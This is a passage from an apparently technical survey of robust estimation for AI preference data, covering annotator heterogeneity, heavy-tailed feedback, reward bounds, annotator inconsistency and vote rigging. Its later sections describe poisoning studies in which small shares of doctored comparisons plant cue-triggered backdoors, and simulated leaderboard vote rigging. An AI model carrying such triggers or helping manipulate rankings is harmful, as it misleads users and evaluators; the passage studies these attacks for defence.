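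Robust methods can make this worse. Suppose an honest 5% of annotators have a mean 0.6σ from everyone else's. With one label per person, they add only 0.017σ² to the variance, and the filter doesn't remove them. Collecting 100 labels per person makes attackers easier to detect, but it also lowers the filter's threshold to 0.023σ². The total variance is then 0.027σ², which is above the threshold, so the filter starts removing the honest minority.

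Inverting votes could be worse. Suppose annotators judge only style, and each votes for their preferred style 80% of the time. Direct answers then win 56% of the pooled votes, a reward gap of 0.24. If a method gives negative trust to the 40% who prefer caveats, it counts their votes for caveats as votes for direct answers, and the fitted gap rises to 1.39. This is an extreme case, because most people agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one, and that agreement would usually keep a minority's trust positive.

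A developer can protect minorities by allowing more heterogeneity, but attackers get the same allowance. Counting a group 0.6σ away as honest requires α = 0.36, which is well beyond the theorem's limit, though the filter can still use that value. With 100 labels per person and no allowance for heterogeneity, a hostile 5% who all give the same average can move the result by about 0.027σ without triggering the filter. With α = 0.36, they can move it by 0.21σ. Deleting the honest minority moves the average by only 0.03σ. Deletion therefore looks better on accuracy alone, but that is because a 5% minority has so little weight in the average.

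A developer can calculate how much is lost with each choice, and can prove that no method distinguishes an honest minority from attackers who give the same labels. To decide whether the minority's views should count, the developer needs to know who the annotators are and whom the model is meant to serve, which can't be worked out mathematically.

Another reply is to return several candidate answers instead of one, as list-decodable methods do. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* studies how to do this when each person supplies only a small batch. A minority could have its own candidate on the list, but so could a group of attackers. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, train four reward models at once and blend their scores. On three sets of simulated robot tasks, this method had the highest average score of those they compared. However, the blend depends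 on the behaviour being judged, not on who is judging it. The method doesn't really meet the objection, because two people who disagree about the same pair still get the same answer.

Gârbacea proposes personalised models within safety limits that apply to everyone, and cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalisation on one benchmark. This should also reduce the incentive to attack, because hostile labels would mostly affect the attacker's own model. But one person rarely gives enough labels to rely on alone. If each label is a vector of 100 numbers, the average of one person's 19 labels has an error of about 2.3σ. For someone in the minority 0.6σ away, the average of everyone's labels is off by only 0.57σ, so it is the better estimate until that person has given about 300 labels. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) also finds that,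 despite corruption, pooling data with others gives better personal estimates than using one's own data alone. Personalised models therefore need a robust way to combine data from people who may be lying.

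## When the variance is infinite or too large to help

Most of the error bounds so far are multiples of σ, the largest standard deviation of the honest data in any direction. These bounds guarantee nothing if σ is infinite, and too little to be useful if σ is finite but much larger than the average a developer wants to estimate.

### Which feedback has heavy tails

Extreme values are a risk in feedback that has no natural upper limit, such as scores on a scale that each rater makes up, the time a user spends reading a response, or the number of messages they send. Choices between two responses and ratings from 1 to 5 are bounded, so they can't produce extreme values.

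Data are heavy-tailed if extreme values are so frequent that the variance, or even the mean, may be infinite. Counting extreme readings gives a rough test. Suppose the share of readings above t falls in proportion to 1/tᵃ for large t. The k-th moment is then finite only if k is below a. If doubling t halves the number of readings above it, a is 1 and the mean is infinite. If doubling t divides the number by about 2.8, a is 1.5, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The variance is finite only if doubling t divides the number by more than 4.

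This test needs many extreme readings. If 100 readings exceed an hour and 40 exceed two hours, the best estimate of a is 1.3, but anything from 1.0 to 1.7 is plausible. An adversary who controls 1% of the data may have invented the entire top 1%, or deleted honest readings that belonged there, so any assumption about the far tail has to rest on something other than the data.

There is little direct evidence about human feedback. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements in which the lengths of gradients computed from language data followed a power law. The researchers explain that most ways of completing a sentence are rare. But those gradients came from text, not from people's judgements, and a power law implies infinite variance only if a is 2 or less. The heavy-tailed errors in the test of AI judges were artificial, so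 they aren't evidence about real feedback either.

### A finite mean without a finite variance

Suppose that only moments up to order k are finite, with k between 1 and 2, and that in every direction the k-th power of the distance from the mean averages at most νᵏ. The constant and spiked distributions still give a lower bound on the error, but the spike can now be farther out, at ν/ε^(1/k) instead of σ/√ε. It still has probability ε, so the two means are ν/ε^(1/k) × ε = νε^(1−1/k) apart. The spiked distribution's k-th moment around its own mean can be up to twice νᵏ, which changes only the constant factor in the bound.

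| Finite moments, k | Height of the spike at ε = 1% | Order of the floor at ε = 1% | Effect of halving ε | ε needed for a floor of 0.1ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10ν | 0.10ν | −29% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 22ν | 0.22ν | −21% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 66ν | 0.66ν | −6% | 1 in 100 billion |

Cleaning the data helps less and less as k approaches 1. At k = 1, the spike at ν/ε shifts the mean by ν, no matter how small ε is.

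Cherapanamjeri, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance*, prove this lower bound and give a polynomial-time algorithm that matches its order. It needs on the order of d/ε points, the same as for bounded variance:

1. Use half of the data to find a rough centre, the data point with the smallest ball around it that contains 60% of the points.
2. In the other half, discard every point beyond a cutoff distance from that centre.
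3. Split the remaining points into blocks and average each block.
4. Look for a direction in which most block averages lie far from the current estimate, move the estimate that way, and repeat.

Step 4 uses a semidefinite program to search all directions at once. The cutoff in step 2 depends on k, so the developer has to know k or guess it. The bound includes a factor of 100 million. With k = 1.5, the theorem would need about 10²⁴ points per coordinate to guarantee an error of ν. The algorithm may do far better than that, but the theorem mainly describes how the error scales.

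Even with clean data, extra samples reduce the error more slowly when the variance is infinite. Once n exceeds d, the best achievable sampling error is of order ν(d/n)^(1−1/k), so halving it takes four times as much data when k = 2, eight times as much when k = 1.5 and 2,048 times as much when k = 1.1. Avoiding this slowdown requires only a finite variance. For a single number, *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ* (2020) constructs an estimator that is as accurate on any distribution with finite variance as the ordinary mean is on Gaussian data, and notes that no estimator can do this if the variance is infinite. The results in *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (2023), which adapt to the distribution instead of assuming the worst case, apply even if no moment above the first is finite.

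### Pruning the data to a core

Heavy-tailed data contain a large core with finite variance. In one dimension, at most a share ε of the honest points can lie more than ν/ε^(1/k) from the mean. If we delete those points, the standard deviation of the rest is at most ν/ε^(1/k−1/2). At ε = 1%, this bound is 2.2ν for k = 1.5 and 6.6ν for k = 1.1.

In many dimensions, each direction has its own extreme points, so deleting 1% of the data for every direction might leave nothing. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a single deletion can work for all directions at once. If the average distance from the mean is at most ν in every direction, half of the points can be chosen so that their variance is at most 32ν² in every direction, however many dimensions there are. A refined version keeps a share 1 − ε of the points, and the remaining points have a standard deviation of the same order as in one dimension.

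The proof treats the choice of core as a game. One player picks which half of the points to keep, and an opponent picks a weighted mix of directions in which to measure their spread. Minimax duality, a standard result about such games, lets the opponent go first, so the proof only needs to find a good half for each mix separately. Adding the directions in a mix with random plus and minus signs gives a single direction, where the bound on average distance applies. Khintchine's inequality, which relates random signed sums to sums of squares, then shows that the points' average spread across the whole mix is at most √2 × ν. At least half of the points have a spread of at most twice this average, and the first player keeps those. Using the same method to prune to bounded third moments instead of second moments would introduce a factor that grows with the dimension.

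The core makes the ordinary filter usable again. Its proof can count honest points outside the core as corrupted, which at most doubles the corrupted share. The filter's error is then of order √ε times the core's standard deviation, and

√ε × ν/ε^(1/k−1/2) = νε^(1−1/k),

which is the floor. The developer never has to identify the core, but he does have to set the filter's threshold for the core's variance. Ignoring constants, that is 4.6ν² for k = 1.5 and 43ν² for k = 1.1. If he sets it lower, the filter may delete honest extremes that make up much of the mean.

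### When there is no mean

If a is 1 or less, the mean may not exist. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with a = 1. It has no mean for a robust estimator to converge to, and the average of a million Cauchy readings is exactly as variable as a single reading.

The median still works. With plenty of data, an adversary who moves 1% of Cauchy readings from one side of the median to the other shifts it by only 0.03 times half the distance between the quartiles. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, but it is symmetric, so its median is also its centre and a sensible substitute.

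Reading times aren't symmetric, so replacing the mean with a measure such as the median changes what is being estimated. Suppose every user of chatbot A reads for 60 seconds, while 90% of chatbot B's users read for 50 seconds and 10% for 300. A is ahead on the median, 60 seconds to 50, but B is ahead on the mean, 75 to 60. The median describes a typical user, while the mean determines total reading time. If the mean is infinite, the developer has to use a measure like the median or cap the recorded times.

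Medians also complicate training. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so gradient descent with it lowers a definite objective, but the coordinate-wise median of the gradients may not be the gradient of any function. A developer who uses the median instead may still get a good model, but can't always say what the training minimizes.

Switching to a median does less harm when a developer predicts reading time from features of a response. If the noise is independent of the features, fitting medians gives the same slopes as fitting means. Pensia and colleagues filter the features and then use least absolute deviation, which fits medians. They assume only that the noise has a finite average size, κ, and prove an error of order κ, which a further step can reduce. But their method still requires the features to have bounded fourth moments.

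### A finite variance larger than the mean

In practice, every log has a longest possible session, so the variance of reading times is always finite, but it can still be too large to be useful. Suppose the share of readings longer than t seconds is 1/t, starting from one second, and the software ends every session after a day. The mean is 12.4 seconds, but σ is 416 seconds. At 1% corruption, σ√ε is 42 seconds, more than three times the mean the developer wants to estimate.

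For this distribution, the unavoidable error is smaller than 42 seconds but still serious. The longest 1% of readings, those above 100 seconds, contribute 7.8 seconds of the 12.4-second mean. If an adversary cuts them all to 100 seconds, the mean falls to 5.6 seconds, and the data look exactly like clean data from a product that ends sessions after 100 seconds. So no estimator can guarantee an error below 3.4 seconds, half the difference between the two means.

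Vectors have the same problem when many features move together. Suppose 4,096 features each have variance 1 and an honest mean of 0.02, so the mean vector has length 1.28. If the features are uncorrelated, σ is 1 and σ√ε is 0.1 at 1% corruption, which is small enough. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 411 in the direction where they all rise together. Then σ is 20 and σ√ε is 2.0, which is larger than 1.28, so the estimate could point in the opposite direction to the honest mean.

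Disagreement between honest annotators can produce correlations like these. If formality affects thousands of features and people disagree about how formal an answer should be, their disagreement adds up along one direction. But σ√ε is the floor for the worst distribution with a given variance. If the developer knew the features were Gaussian and knew their covariance, the floor would be about 0.25, and 1% corruption would be manageable.

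### Does diversity make large models impossible to secure?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this problem prevents large AI models from being both accurate and secure. They claim that such models train on data from users, some of them fake, and need enormous numbers of parameters because high accuracy seems to require memorizing the data. They also claim that honest users differ fundamentally and would complete "vaccines are" or "the greatest tennis player of all time is" differently, however much data each provides. Because training repeatedly averages vectors computed from users' data, they conclude that securing training is unlikely to be easier than robust mean estimation.

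The lower bound again comes from two explanations of the same data. Suppose N users each submit a vector of length at most Δ, and f of them are malicious. Along some direction, N − f users report −Δ and the other f report +Δ. If the f users reporting +Δ are malicious, the honest average is −Δ. If they are honest and f of the others are malicious, the honest average is higher by 2fΔ/(N − f). The data are the same in both cases, so no estimator can guarantee an error below half that difference, fΔ/(N − f).

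They then assume that Δ grows like √d. With 10¹² parameters, Δ is a million. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the unavoidable error is about 1,000.

The theorem is right, but I think the paper relies too heavily on its assumption about Δ. In the bad case, the vectors of an honest 0.1% of users are two million units from everyone else's in a single direction. But a vector can also have length √d because it has a trillion unrelated coordinates of ordinary size. With a billion such users, changing 0.1% of them needn't cause an error of 1,000. The honest vectors are nearly perpendicular, so removing even the worst-chosen million moves the average by only about 1. A coordinated attack in one direction could move the plain average by 1,000, but it would also produce the excess variance that a filter is designed to detect. The length of users' vectors therefore matters less than how their differences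 are spread over directions. The paper's evidence, such as software that can identify an author from their writing, shows that users differ, but not that their differences lie along the same direction.

Two other steps are questionable. The paper notes that an algorithm that secures every learning problem would have to solve mean estimation. No algorithm can therefore secure every learning problem, but training a language model might not be one of the hard ones. Distance between parameters is also an imperfect measure of harm. An error of 1,000 spread evenly over 10¹² parameters changes each by 0.001, and the effect on the model's answers depends on the direction of those changes.

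El-Mhamdi and colleagues note an exception. If users' data all come from the same distribution and each user provides enough, earlier proofs show that training can resist any malicious minority. They think these conditions are unrealistic for most large models. Preference labels come closer to meeting them, because the votes are bounded and a reward model fitted to fixed features can be much smaller. With 4,096 features, Δ = 64 and one malicious user in 1,000, the same formula gives an error of 0.064 instead of 1,000.

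El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that the most important thing missing may be a large, secure database of reliable human judgements, and they call for better ways to certify who supplies data. Their warning about fake accounts is harder to answer than the one about dimension. If generative AI makes fake accounts cheap enough, malicious users may no longer be a minority, and then no estimator would be reliable.

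### Votes are bounded but rewards are not

Binary votes have a variance of at most 1/4, so none of the failures above affects the vote share. But a reward model converts vote shares into reward gaps, and under the Bradley–Terry model the gap is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. The table shows which reward gaps are consistent with an observed share if an adversary may have replaced 1% of the votes.

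| Observed share for A | Possible honest shares | Possible reward gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% to 61% | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| 90% | 89% to 91% | 2.09 to 2.31 |
| 95% | 94% to 96% | 2.75 to 3.18 |
| 99% | 98% to 100% | 3.89 to infinity |

A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This factor is 4 at 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%, and it grows without bound as p approaches 1. Even without an attacker, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite if each pair of responses has its own gap and three honest annotators all prefer A.

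Mandal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that rewards are bounded and that each preference probability p stays away from 0 and 1. Their constant κ is then an upper limit on 1/(p(1 − p)). One of their three bounds is proportional to κ, and another includes a term proportional to κ. The bound on rewards is weak, though. In their linear model with d features, the reward for one step can be as large as √d in magnitude. With 100 features, the reward gap can therefore reach 20, and κ can reach 485 million.

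Their result for uniform coverage has no κ but includes a factor of exp(2L), where L bounds the length of a response's feature vector. This factor seems to play the same role as κ, because longer feature vectors allow more lopsided preferences. Raising L from 1 to 5 increases it from 7.4 to about 22,000. The theorems for R³M and for joint estimation of rewards and annotators' reliability also assume bounded rewards.

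The assumption is false for some real comparisons, because nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish. This is harmless if the developer only needs to know which response is better, since reward gaps of 4 and 40 give the same ranking. It matters when training adds up rewards across prompts, because a policy could gain 20 on one prompt, lose 1 on each of fifteen others, and still look like an improvement.

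A simple remedy is to train the model as if 1% of each vote went to the other side. Unanimous votes then give a gap of 4.6 instead of infinity, while the gap at 60% only falls from 0.41 to 0.40. By contrast, if a developer assumes that 1% of labels were flipped at random and corrects for it, an observed 99% becomes 100%, and the gap becomes infinite.

### Truncation and clipping

Truncation discards values beyond a limit, while clipping moves them to the limit. Both make the variance finite but introduce a bias. The table shows the results of clipping the reading times above, which have a true mean of 12.4 seconds.

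| Longest reading allowed | Mean after clipping | Bias | Largest shift from 1% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12.4 s | 0 | 864 s |
| Ten minutes | 7.4 s | −5.0 s | 6.0 s |
| 100 seconds | 5.6 s | −6.8 s | 1.0 s |
| One minute | 5.1 s | −7.3 s | 0.6 s |

A limit of 100 seconds gives the smallest total of bias and shift, 7.8 seconds. Truncation adds more bias than clipping at the same limit. For example, discarding the readings above ten minutes gives a mean of 6.4 seconds, while clipping them to ten minutes gives 7.4.

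In one dimension, the best limit is generally about ν/ε^(1/k) from the centre. The bias and the largest shift that corruption can cause are then both of order νε^(1−1/k), so this simple method achieves the lowest possible order of error. Without corruption, the limit can rise as data accumulate, and the bias disappears. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues choose their cutoff this way and bound the bias from truncation by 2ν(d/n)^(1−1/k).

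When a developer compares two products, the bias cancels if the products have similar tails. But if a new version keeps a few users reading for hours and changes nothing else, a limit of 100 seconds hides the difference.

Clipping limits the length of vectors, so it doesn't stop the hiding attack, whose corrupted vectors have ordinary lengths. It is therefore useful before filtering but can't replace it. Clipping also reduces the influence of honest people whose vectors are unusually long. If one group's vectors are twice the limit, clipping halves that group's weight.

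### The median of block means

Another remedy is to split the data into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages. This protects against extreme but honest readings, because each one affects only one block's average. Kamath compares this estimator with the plain mean for honest data with bounded variance. For a failure probability β, the plain mean's error bound is of order σ√(1/(βn)), while the bound for the median of block means is of order σ√(log(1/β)/n). With 10,000 readings and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, these bounds are 10σ and 0.04σ, ignoring constants.

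That guarantee uses a number of blocks proportional to log(1/β), which is about 14 here. This is far too few if some readings are corrupted, because 100 bad readings among 10,000 could spoil all 14 blocks. The developer needs blocks of fewer than 50 readings to keep a majority of them clean at ε = 1%.

Small blocks create a bias when the data are skewed. In the earlier example, 99% of people read for 60 seconds and 1% for 660, so the mean is 66. With blocks of 25, 78% contain no long reading, so the median of the block means is 60, 6 seconds too low. Blocks of 100 would remove this bias, because most would contain a long reading and the median would be 66. But an attacker who controls 1% of the data could then spoil well over half the blocks.

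In many dimensions, the choice of median matters again. With the geometric or coordinate-wise median of the block means, Kamath's bound becomes σ√(d log(1/β)/n), which is 0.37σ for 100 dimensions with the same sample size and failure probability. Estimators that check every direction achieve σ√(d/n) + σ√(log(1/β)/n), or 0.14σ in the same case.

### Ranks and limits per person

Ranks work well when people choose their own rating scales. If one rater scores responses from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1,000, the second has 100 times as much influence on the average. Replacing each person's scores with their ranking removes that advantage, so a hostile rater gains no extra influence by submitting huge scores.

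The drawback of using ranks is that they discard strength of preference. Suppose two raters score response A one point above B, 10 to 9 and 8 to 7, and a third gives A 0 and B 10. The average score is 6 for A and 8.7 for B, but A wins on ranks by two votes to one. Using ranks stops an attack if the third rater is hostile, but it hides the most important judgement in the data if that rater noticed a dangerous error in A. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which is true.

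In engagement counts, extreme values often come from heavy users rather than isolated readings. Suppose 990 users send 10 messages each and 10 users send 1,000 each. The heavy users are 1% of the people but send just over half of the messages, so an attacker who takes over their accounts can control the average. If the developer counts at most 50 messages per person, the heavy users' share of the counted messages falls to 4.8%.

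This limit also changes how much each user's opinion counts. Suppose every message carries a vote, and 60% of the light users' votes but only 20% of the heavy users' votes favour option A. Option A gets 40% of all votes without the limit and 58% with it, so the winner changes even if everyone is honest. The limit moves the target from the average message towards the average person. That may well be the better target for a chatbot meant to serve everyone, but a company that charges per message might prefer to count every message equally.

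## How much preference data is corrupted and what that does to trained models

Most of the examples so far assume that 1% or 5% of the data are corrupted. The true share is hard to measure because a hostile label can look exactly like an honest one. Researchers have instead measured how often annotators contradict themselves, and have deliberately corrupted a known share of the data to see how it affects the trained model.

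### Annotators who contradict themselves

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a person rates two very similar items inconsistently, meaning at least 15 points apart. It uses data from PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings were inconsistent for 36% of the pairs in PluriHarms and 20% in PRISM. In an appendix that uses a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate is 55%, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included.

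Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as a change of mind. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a rewording of it 0. The team examined 44 cases of inconsistent ratings for an identical item. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 57% of cases, formed one on the spot in 32%, and misunderstood the task in most of the rest.

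The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differed in substance, so different ratings could be correct. On the three pairs the team judged equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. PluriHarms also targets cases on which people disagree, so ordinary comparisons may well produce fewer contradictions.

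These figures also give a rough estimate of how many annotators click at random. Two random ratings between 0 and 100 differ by more than 30 points 49% of the time. On the mildest of the three equivalent pairs, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, so probably no more than about 10% were rating at random. On the reactor pair, 24% did. Nearly all the same people rated both pairs, so most of the extra inconsistency must come from the prompts rather than a fixed group of careless annotators. This check doesn't detect annotators who always click in the same place.

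Careless annotators would do limited damage if they made up 10% of the pool. If attentive annotators give a prompt an average score of 80 out of 100, replacing a tenth of them with random clickers lowers the average to 77. An attacker who controlled the same share of annotators could lower it to 72.

### Inconsistency is not attack

In the theory, an honest but inconsistent annotator adds to the noise σ, not to the corrupted fraction ε. The PluriHarms differences suggest that a single rating is off by roughly 20 points. If the errors are independent, averaging the ratings of 100 annotators reduces the error to about 2 points, but averaging doesn't reduce the error from hostile ratings in this way.

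But the honest errors may not be symmetric. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so the choice of annotators affects the result. To see how much, Ghafouri and colleagues ran a simulation:

1. For each annotator and each type of harm, divide the variance of the person's ratings within that type by the variance of their ratings of randomly chosen prompts.
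2. Split the annotators at the median of this ratio. With all 100 included, each pool would have about 50 people.
3. For each prompt, repeatedly draw five annotators from a pool and record whether most of them rate the prompt as harmful, with 50 as the cutoff.
4. Compare the verdicts with those from draws of five among all annotators.

The verdict changed for 17 prompts with the consistent pool and for 11 with the inconsistent pool, or 11.3% and 7.3% if the simulation used all 150 prompts. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 18.6%, for the share of verdicts that change when inconsistent annotators are filtered out. That is roughly the sum of the two results, but filtering leaves only the consistent pool, so 11.3% seems the better figure.

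It isn't clear that the consistent pool gives better answers. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt 100 and spreads their ratings on other topics gets a low ratio, while one who rates a request for safety advice below a request for instructions gets a higher ratio, even though the second annotator may have read the prompts more carefully. This could partly explain why the consistent annotators look stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model is still an open question.

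Filtering annotators by consistency could increase the share who are hostile. Suppose 5 of 100 annotators are hostile and follow a fixed rule, which makes them perfectly consistent. If a developer drops the least consistent half, all 50 dropped annotators are honest and the hostile share doubles to 10%.

Screening people in advance wouldn't help much either. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, though *PluriHarms* reports that traits such as education help explain why annotators disagree with each other. A developer therefore has to test consistency directly by repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, and say that a reliable estimate of one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. For someone who rates 2,000 items, repeating 5% means 100 repeats and adds 5% to the cost. NVIDIA's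 annotators gave about 19 labels each, so even the minimum number of repeats would roughly double the cost of such a project.

### Ordinary users as annotators

Chatbot companies also collect labels from their users, for example by occasionally showing them two answers and asking which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but nobody pays them to read both answers. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that the usual checks don't work here, because the company doesn't control the prompts and can't make users repeat a judgement.

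Their solution is to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than not, while careless users choose it half the time. If attentive users would choose the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where η is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for a fully attentive user. An algorithm estimates the distribution of η across users, infers each user's η from their votes, and keeps only the labels of attentive users. Cai and Li report that this improved the alignment of the models they trained.

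The method needs many votes per user. If μ is 70%, the gap between an attentive user and one who votes by coin toss is 20 percentage points, or two standard errors after 25 votes. If μ is 60%, reaching two standard errors takes about 100 votes.

The developer also has to know μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be paying full attention to two closely matched models. Alternatively, the stronger model might always give the better answer while the user guesses on 80% of prompts. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few tens of comparisons, but with 30 comparisons the standard error is about 9 points, which is too large to tell 60% from 70%.

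The model accounts for careless voters but not malicious ones, so an attacker who votes honestly on most prompts and lies on a few looks attentive. This filter, too, could remove honest users with minority preferences, because someone who likes the weaker model's style looks careless.

### Manipulated votes in public rankings

Anyone can vote on public leaderboards, and a high position is valuable advertising. Min, Pang and colleagues simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, 2025). They found that a few hundred rigged votes, about 0.03% of the total, could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, rigging raised a small Microsoft model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one. The team reported the problem to Chatbot Arena in September 2024 and rigged no votes on the live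 site.

Measuring such an attack as a share of all votes understates its size. With 1.7 million votes spread over 129 models, the average model is involved in about 26,000 votes. An extra 260 wins for that model would be only 0.015% of all votes but 1% of the model's own, and many models are separated by less than that.

Rankings can be this fragile without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that deleting two votes changes the leader on Chatbot Arena. The paper also applies the same test to other leaderboards and to sport. The method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and refits the ranking to confirm the change. Because the search is approximate, a smaller set of votes might sometimes be enough to change the ranking.

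| Data | Judges | Results deleted to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench may be more robust partly because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, as the paper suggests. But basketball games have no annotators, and their ranking is nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, so a close race at the top is enough to make a ranking fragile. MT-bench ranks only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them. Much like the reversal threshold for a vote between two options, these percentages therefore measure how close the leaders are, not how many votes are bad.

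Careless voting can also shift rankings. The paper cites a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. It also cites defences against deliberate rigging, including user authentication, limits on how often people can vote, and detection of malicious votes. The first two, unlike any estimator, make it harder to control a large share of accounts.

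### Poisoning experiments

Researchers study what corrupted labels do to a language model by corrupting a known share of its preference data and training on the result, a method called data poisoning. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) did this with 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. The poisoned data was meant to have an effect only when a particular cue appeared in the user's prompt.

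One attack poisoned 3% of the comparisons and made the model mention a chosen company or political topic. The other poisoned 5% and lowered the quality of the model's answers, as scored by a public reward model. The table shows some results when the cue was present. The mention figures are averages over four targets.

| Model | Poisoned share | What the team measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9b | 3% | Answers mentioning the target | +0.7 points |
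| Llama-3-8b | 3% | Answers mentioning the target | +43 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 3% | Answers mentioning the target | +82 points |
| OLMo-7b | 5% | Helpfulness score | −21 points |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 5% | Helpfulness score | −58 points |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 5% | Honesty score | −12 points |

Without the cue, most of the poisoned models stayed within about 2% of a clean model on the same measures. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the first attack's average effect rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 points at 14 billion, then fell to 54 points at 32 billion.

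The poisoned share alone doesn't predict the damage. Poisoning 3% of the data raised how often Llama-3-8b mentioned a target company by 6 points with one cue and by 97 points with another. The effect also spread to cues that weren't in the training data. Models trained to give unhelpful answers when the prompt named the year 2024 or 2025 did the same for 2026 and 2027, but not for earlier years.

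Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises roughly linearly with the share. In one of their fitted lines, for Llama-3-8b and the same company, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, starting from 0.06% with no poison. A share of 0.1% would then raise the frequency only to 0.07%, while a share of 3% would raise it to about 4.5%. Small shares therefore appear to do almost nothing for this model and cue, although the paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

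*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons used to train two models with DPO, so that a cue would make them voice unsolicited negative opinions about AI. Both models did this more often on new prompts, while still improving on a standard benchmark. The attack worked only partially, in that the models learned to prefer the poisoned answers but didn't always write such answers on new prompts.

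### Why a small average error can hide a large change

The results without the cue fit the theory. If an adversary controls 3% of the data, no estimator can guarantee an error below about 0.12σ in the average gradient. That error is fairly small, and the models' ordinary behaviour hardly changed. Surprisingly, poisoning 3% of the data can change more than 80% of the answers when the cue is present.

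The adversary supplies 3% of the whole dataset but close to 100% of the comparisons that contain the cue. The honest comparisons show the model how to answer without the cue but provide almost no evidence about how to answer with it. No robust estimator can work on the comparisons that contain the cue, because far more than half of them are corrupted.

A model can misbehave on prompts that contain a rare cue even if it has a good average score or a guarantee about its average behaviour. If one real prompt in 10,000 contains the cue and the model misbehaves on 80% of those prompts, the overall rate of misbehaviour is 0.008%. A test with 1,000 typical prompts has only about a 10% chance of including the cue.

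Ranking manipulation is another case in which a small average error can have large consequences. The rigged votes barely change the models' scores, but they can change their order, which people pay attention to. In both cases, a developer needs to know the error in the result that matters, such as the gap between the top two models or the answers to a certain kind of prompt.

### Tests of defences on language-model data

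Fu and colleagues also tested whether other training losses resist poisoning, using Llama-2-7b and averaging the drops in helpfulness and harmlessness. The average drop was 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a version of DPO designed for random label errors. This small benefit isn't surprising, because the poisoned labels all depend on the same cue. IPO, a loss intended to reduce overfitting, had a smaller drop of 22.7 points, but it also changed the model's helpfulness more when the cue was absent, by 21 points compared with 12 for DPO.

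Filtering the data has worked better than changing the loss, although not in tests against an attacker. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public comparisons and trained reward models on the 26 million that remained after curation. People first checked a small set of labels, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more data, using the checked labels as examples. Reward models trained on the results were used to help decide which of the other comparisons to keep.

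One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model that Liu and colleagues compared it with, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. They attribute the improvement to the quality of the data as well as its quantity. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They also tested variants of an earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model with modified losses, and none had a higher average score than the original, though they caution that this may not hold for other models.

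The 35% of comparisons left out isn't an estimate of ε, because most of the 40 million never had human labels, and disagreement with a reward model can mean that a comparison is wrong, difficult or just unusual. This kind of filter also depends on a clean reward model. One that has learned from poisoned comparisons will agree with them, so the filter will keep them. The human-checked labels reduce this risk, just as a few trusted points help to choose between candidate averages, but only if the labels cover the prompts the attacker targeted.

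R³M, which limits the influence of improbable labels, raised win rates by about four points on existing data, but that test had no planted attack. None of these studies tested covariance filtering on language-model preference data.

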